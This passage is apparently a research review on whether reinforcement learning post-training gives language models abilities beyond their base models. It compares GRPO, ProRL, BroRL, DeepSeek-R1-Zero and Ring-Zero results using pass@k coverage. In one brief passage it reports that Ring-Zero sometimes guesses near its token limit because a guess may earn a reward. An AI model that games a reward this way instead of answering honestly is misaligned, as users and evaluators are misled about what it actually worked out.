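*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to the claim that reinforcement learning can teach new skills. Qwen3 and Llama models saw examples of coloured grids before and after a transformation, and had to write a program that performs it, choosing from 119 basic operations. Models fine-tuned only on single operations solved no two-operation problems after GRPO. When the fine-tuning included two-operation examples, GRPO raised pass@64 by 2.1 points, but the gain vanished at 256 attempts or more. Scores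 on problems with three or four operations did not improve.

The fine-tuning examples helped only if they required two operations. Flipping a grid horizontally and vertically is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model can learn that example as a single operation. An 8-billion-parameter model reached a pass@64 of 18.3% when fine-tuned on examples without such shortcuts, compared with 0.6% on examples with them.

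Another difference is that the string problem gives the functions and their order, so the model only has to apply them. In the grid task, the model has to find the operations itself, from up to 14,161 ordered pairs and 1.7 million ordered triples. Learning to apply a longer sequence of given operations is probably much easier than learning to find the sequence.

In each of the successful experiments, the models already had the component skills in some usable form. During training, they either solved a problem completely now and then or received partial credit for getting closer. The problems were only a little harder than those the models could already solve, and gains shrank as that gap grew.

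That boundary can move during training. If each step is 90% reliable, a group of eight rollouts is more likely than not to contain a success on problems of up to 23 steps. At 99% reliability, the limit rises to 247 steps.

### How far the results carry to mathematics

In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required combining two of them. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

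Sun and colleagues had more success with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on individual features, such as a moving container or gravity, the model solved 60–70% of problems in several new combinations of those features, up from almost none. They suggest that code is easier to combine because a programmer can join two parts of a simulation, while a mathematical problem may need a new idea to connect its parts. But the model almost never solved programming problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that a ball's path repeats exactly.

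Results on Countdown number puzzles suggest that the form of a combination matters as well as its size. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented each solution as a tree of calculations. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalized to puzzles with more numbers and to tree shapes absent from training. They learned balanced shapes such as (a + b) × (c − d) before lopsided ones, and remained weak on shapes with most of the calculation on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

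Training on combined problems helps in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to one becomes a quantity in the next. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after training on joined pairs, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. But if success on each problem is independent, the smaller model's accuracy per problem only has to rise from 74% to 89% to produce its gain. The improvement could therefore come from greater reliability on each step, which on chains this short would count as consistency.

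Training on tasks that combine skills may also be a better use of training than teaching each skill separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improved the individual skills more than training on individual skills improved performance on the combined tasks.

The starting model seems to matter outside chess too. Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters mainly on mathematical text and saved copies after 10 to 200 billion tokens. As in chess, copies with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after it. The test measured only pass@1, so it does not show whether the gains included solutions the model could not produce before.

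Ordinary mathematics training makes new abilities harder to produce and detect, for two reasons. Strong base models already solve most problems on the usual benchmarks given enough attempts, which leaves little for training to add. Partial credit is also harder to give than in programming, because a program can count the tests that code passes but cannot easily judge a partial proof written in English.

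Training on a large mixed collection also spends little time on the few problems that the base model cannot solve at all. The DELTA run went through its 742 puzzles, which all required the same kind of solution, about 29 times in 450 steps. A run with 128 questions per step, drawn from a varied set of 10,000, would go through each question about six times in the same number of steps. If the model needs to train for a long time without improvement before it learns such a problem, a run of that length would probably end too early.

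## Does longer or larger training reach beyond the base model?

Much of the evidence that base models catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning comes from short training of small models on narrow data. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 450 steps on 2,000 competition problems, and most of the public mathematics models they tested had been trained only on GSM8K and MATH. On the DELTA puzzles, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising sharply. A critic can fairly object that short runs like Yue's end too soon to show what reinforcement learning can add.

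However, coverage fell as training went on in Yue and colleagues' run, so more steps on the same 2,000 problems would probably have lowered it further. A fair test of the objection needs either longer training on more varied problems or a much larger model, and researchers have tried both.

### ProRL: longer training on a wider mix of tasks

The best-known test of longer training is NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). Mingjie Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and reported that, on tasks where the base model was weak, ProRL let the model solve problems the base model could not. Sun and colleagues say these gains occurred on two-dimensional letter puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of about 100 kinds of automatically generated problems.

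The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is small and had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's technical report on the trained model, lists the training problems.

| Kind of problem | Number | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | Right or wrong |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | Partial credit |
| Science | 25,000 | Right or wrong |
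| Programming | 24,000 | Partial credit (share of tests passed) |
| Following instructions | 10,000 | Partial credit |

The method is GRPO with changes meant to keep the model's output varied. It samples at a temperature of 1.2, skips questions whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, and lets a token's probability rise by 40% before clipping, instead of the usual 20%. It also keeps a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001), which grows as the model moves away from the reference model and limits further change. The method therefore periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training and restarts the optimiser. After each reset, the penalty limits how far the model moves from that copy, not from the original base model.

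Training took eight consecutive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours, and the researchers adjusted the settings as problems appeared. When programming scores dropped sharply in the first run, they reset the reference model. When the model began repeating its answers without stopping, they penalised responses that did not end properly. They based these decisions partly on questions from the final tests, including AIME 2024, so the scores on those tests may be slightly too high.

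A second version, ProRL v2, ran for 3,000 steps. If it used the first version's usual settings of 256 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, it would have generated about 12 million rollouts, compared with about 460,000 in Yue and colleagues' run. It would also have gone through the 136,000 problems fewer than six times, whereas Yue and colleagues went through theirs about 29 times.

The first version raised pass@1 by 14.7 points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming. The average score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points, partly because of formatting. The puzzles required answer tags, but the base model boxed its answers as it would for a mathematics problem, so it did badly even on simple arithmetic. Training often brought no meaningful progress on several harder kinds of puzzle.

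### A retest with thousands of attempts

These are average scores, but the dispute is about coverage. Wu and colleagues gave both versions of ProRL and their base model the same 3,404 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on ProRL. The table shows how many questions each model solved at least once.

| Model and subject | Both solve | Only ProRL solves | Only the base model solves | Neither solves |
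|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1, mathematics | 1,355 | 5 | 56 | 131 |
| ProRL v1, other subjects | 1,045 | 31 | 107 | 674 |
| ProRL v2, mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| ProRL v2, other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

The base model solved 2,563 questions, and each version of ProRL solved 2,436. Compared with the first version, the second solved 12 more questions that the base model missed, but failed 12 more that the base model solved. In all, the second version solved 48 of the 841 questions that the base model missed, or just under 6%.

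On Reasoning Gym, the result depended on the puzzle.

- On nine tasks, ProRL led with few attempts and the base model caught up. In a hard version of graph colouring, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles with one attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts.
- On three tasks, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts shown. In "arc_1d" the model infers a rule from rows of coloured cells, in "boxnet" it plans how to move boxes to their targets, and in "graph_color_vertex20" it colours a network of 20 points.
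- On another three, the base model overtook ProRL. In "leg_counting", ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but after 1,024 attempts the base model led by 40% to 30%.

With only a few hundred attempts, the slow catching up on some of these tasks could have passed for a new ability.

Formatting is a less likely explanation for the three tasks where ProRL stayed ahead. Suppose the base model used the right tags in only 1% of its responses, and a tenth of those were correct. It would succeed once in 1,000 attempts, which budgets of this size would often reveal. The gains also fit the controlled experiments, in which new abilities appeared when a model started out weak but received partial credit. In mathematics, where the reward was all or nothing, v2 solved only nine new questions. But ProRL did not vary starting ability and partial credit separately, so the match is only suggestive.

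Both findings are harder to interpret because the base model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. That training gave it wide coverage in mathematics, which left only 136 of the 1,547 questions for reinforcement learning to add. On the puzzles, ProRL may have relied on habits of searching and checking that came from DeepSeek-R1. Its gains therefore don't show what prolonged training would add to a model that had only been pretrained.

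Lucky guesses also make the counts of solved problems less reliable. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 and ProRL v1 solved 83.3%. Random guessing would solve almost every AIME problem in that many attempts, so the base model's lead is weak evidence that it reasons better. Luck can also hide a real gain from training, because a problem that only ProRL can work out counts as solvable by both models if the base model guesses the answer once.

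### More rollouts instead of more steps

*BroRL* (Mingjie Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL's mathematics scores levelled off at 3,000 steps and then fell with further training. The scores rose again when training continued from the 3,000-step checkpoint with 512 rollouts per question instead of 16.

Their explanation comes from a simplified model of a single update, in which the language model picks one token and some tokens are correct. The tokens that appear in the sample never reduce the total probability of a correct token. The tokens that don't appear can reduce it, because their probabilities also shift when the others change. For a token with probability p, the expected size of this second effect depends on

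p²(1−p)ᴺ

where N is the number of rollouts. At p = 1%, the factor (1−p)ᴺ is 0.85 with 16 rollouts and 0.006 with 512, so the harmful effect nearly disappears.

The plateau therefore came from the training settings, not the model. But *BroRL* mainly compares its results with the ProRL checkpoint, so its higher scores could still come from solutions that the original base model sometimes wrote.

NVIDIA says that ProRL v2 brought sustained gains in both pass@1 and pass@k. This is compatible with the losses that Wu and colleagues found if the gains were at smaller k. The gains also depend on the subject and the token limit. Yang found that v2's improvement on physics, at the token limit used in training, came from finishing its answers within that limit.

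*MATH-Beyond* (2025) takes problems that a base model failed in all of 1,024 attempts and counts how many its trained version solves in 1,024 attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning, including prolonged training, solved only a modest share, even though selecting problems this way slightly favours the trained model. A base model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 1,024, but a 40% chance of solving it in another 1,024. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which had learned from a stronger model's long solutions, did better. *MATH-Beyond* concludes that reinforcement learning may be failing to find the right solutions, even though the models could learn them.

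### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its starting point

DeepSeek-R1-Zero avoids the problem of a distilled start because DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. That makes about 5.3 million rollouts and 1.6 passes through the training questions. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model, much as NVIDIA did for ProRL.

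Pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised the final model's score to 86.7%. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) records that an earlier version of the paper gave 71.0% for pass@1 and the same 86.7% for voting. The gain from voting means that the trained model's answers to some problems still varied between attempts, and that the most common answer was often correct.

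Neither measure shows how many of the problems DeepSeek-V3-Base could already solve. A pass@1 of 15.6% could mean that it solved every problem occasionally, or that it always solved the same few and never the rest. Telling these apart would require sampling the base model repeatedly on each problem.

Part of the gain also came from allowing longer responses. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit on response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. Some responses must have been reaching the old limit.

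### Self-checking before reinforcement learning

R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them. *DeepSeek-R1* calls this an "aha moment" and presents it as a sign that the model had developed new ways of reasoning by itself. But the base model may already have reasoned in these ways, though rarely.

Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning. Other pretrained models reflect less often. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a pretrained model reflected unprompted in about 0.6% of its MATH-500 responses. At that rate, a batch of 512 rollouts like R1-Zero's would contain about three such responses, which is enough for training to reinforce the habit if it helps.

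The ability also appears when researchers prompt for it. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gives models reasoning that contains a mistake and tests whether they can still reach the right answer. In one version, the model has to continue from its own incorrect reasoning followed by "Wait,". Models showed some ability to recover throughout pretraining. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait" through the pretraining and mid-training of one base model. It also re-examines an example from the DAPO project, in which a trained model seemed to have started writing "wait a moment", and finds that it was an isolated case.

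Yue and colleagues print a solution in which the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B does such checking, but weakly. The AIME 2024 problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model sets up a correct equation but makes an arithmetic mistake and gets a negative number of people. It writes that this is impossible and tries again, reaches another contradiction, then changes its approach and gives the correct answer, 73.

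However, the final attempt contains two errors of 100 that cancel out. The model gives the sum of the four ownership figures as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later writes 805 instead of 905. Without reinforcement learning, the base model could evidently notice an impossible result and start again, but it didn't find the actual mistake.

A base model that writes "wait" can't necessarily correct itself well. Reinforcement learning could make its self-correction more reliable, and because gains in reliability compound over a long solution, the model could then solve problems it previously couldn't. Counting reflective words can't test whether training has this effect.

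### Ring-Zero: a trillion parameters

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) reports the same kind of training on a far larger model. The base model, Ling-2.5-1T-Base, has a trillion parameters and uses about 63 billion of them for each token. The team applied reinforcement learning to it directly, with 16 rollouts per question and no human-written solutions, although its pretraining data included human writing. The response limit started at 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000.

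Size made a large difference. The larger model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a 104-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 71.7% after 5,200 steps. The smaller model could do better than its own reinforcement learning had achieved, because it scored 86.2% when Tang and colleagues fine-tuned its base version on solutions from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

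They describe training as a "discovery" phase followed by a "sharpening" phase, because pass@1,024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They infer that training first gave the model access to new ways of solving problems and then made it use them more reliably.

This supports a claim about order more than one about new abilities. Showing that training went beyond the base model would require the untrained model's pass@1,024, measured with a suitable prompt and the same token limit. Tang and colleagues describe the shape of the curve but give no figure for the untrained model, and they do not report which problems became solvable.

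The early rise in coverage could have other causes. A pretrained model often fails to give its answer in the required form, and coverage rises when it learns to, as happened in the Countdown experiment. The growing response limit could also have raised coverage if the tests used the same limit. The plateau doesn't prove that discovery had stopped, because pass@1,024 cannot rise much further once a model solves nearly every problem in a test.

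In smaller runs, coverage also rose early in training but ended below its starting level. Wu and colleagues found this on AIME 2025 and Minerva, measuring coverage at 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues' run followed the same pattern on MATH500.

Tang and colleagues use "discovery" to mean something close to what others in this debate call better access to rare solutions. They say that training unlocks abilities that were dormant after pretraining, and that the knowledge from pretraining is a "rigid upper bound" that reinforcement learning cannot exceed. They did not test that bound, so their paper isn't evidence that scale lets training exceed the base model, even though they report a rise in pass@1,024.

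The trillion-parameter model also began to check its work, compare several approaches and number its steps without special rewards, whereas the 104-billion-parameter model had needed a hand-designed reward for some of this. Tang and colleagues illustrate these habits with sample responses but do not compare how often they occur in the trained and untrained models. Some of the habits clearly come from pretraining. For example, the model uses phrases such as "brain fart" and "wing it", which Tang and colleagues attribute to internet discussions in its training data. Near the token limit, it sometimes guesses, presumably because a guess may earn a reward and an unfinished response cannot.

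### What AI proofs of open problems add

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. No training data contained those proofs, so language models can do more than repeat solutions they have seen. But a base model can also write things that nobody has written before, so the proofs do not establish whether reinforcement learning took a model beyond its base. The published accounts do not separate the effects of reinforcement learning, pretraining, scale and search. Search matters especially when a program can check proofs, because a system can then make a huge number of attempts and needs only one to succeed. A direct test would give the model from before reinforcement learning the same search method, checker and amount of computation. If that model also found the proof, reinforcement learning was not necessary for the result. Repeated failure where the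 trained model succeeded would be strong evidence that reinforcement learning had made the proof practical to find.
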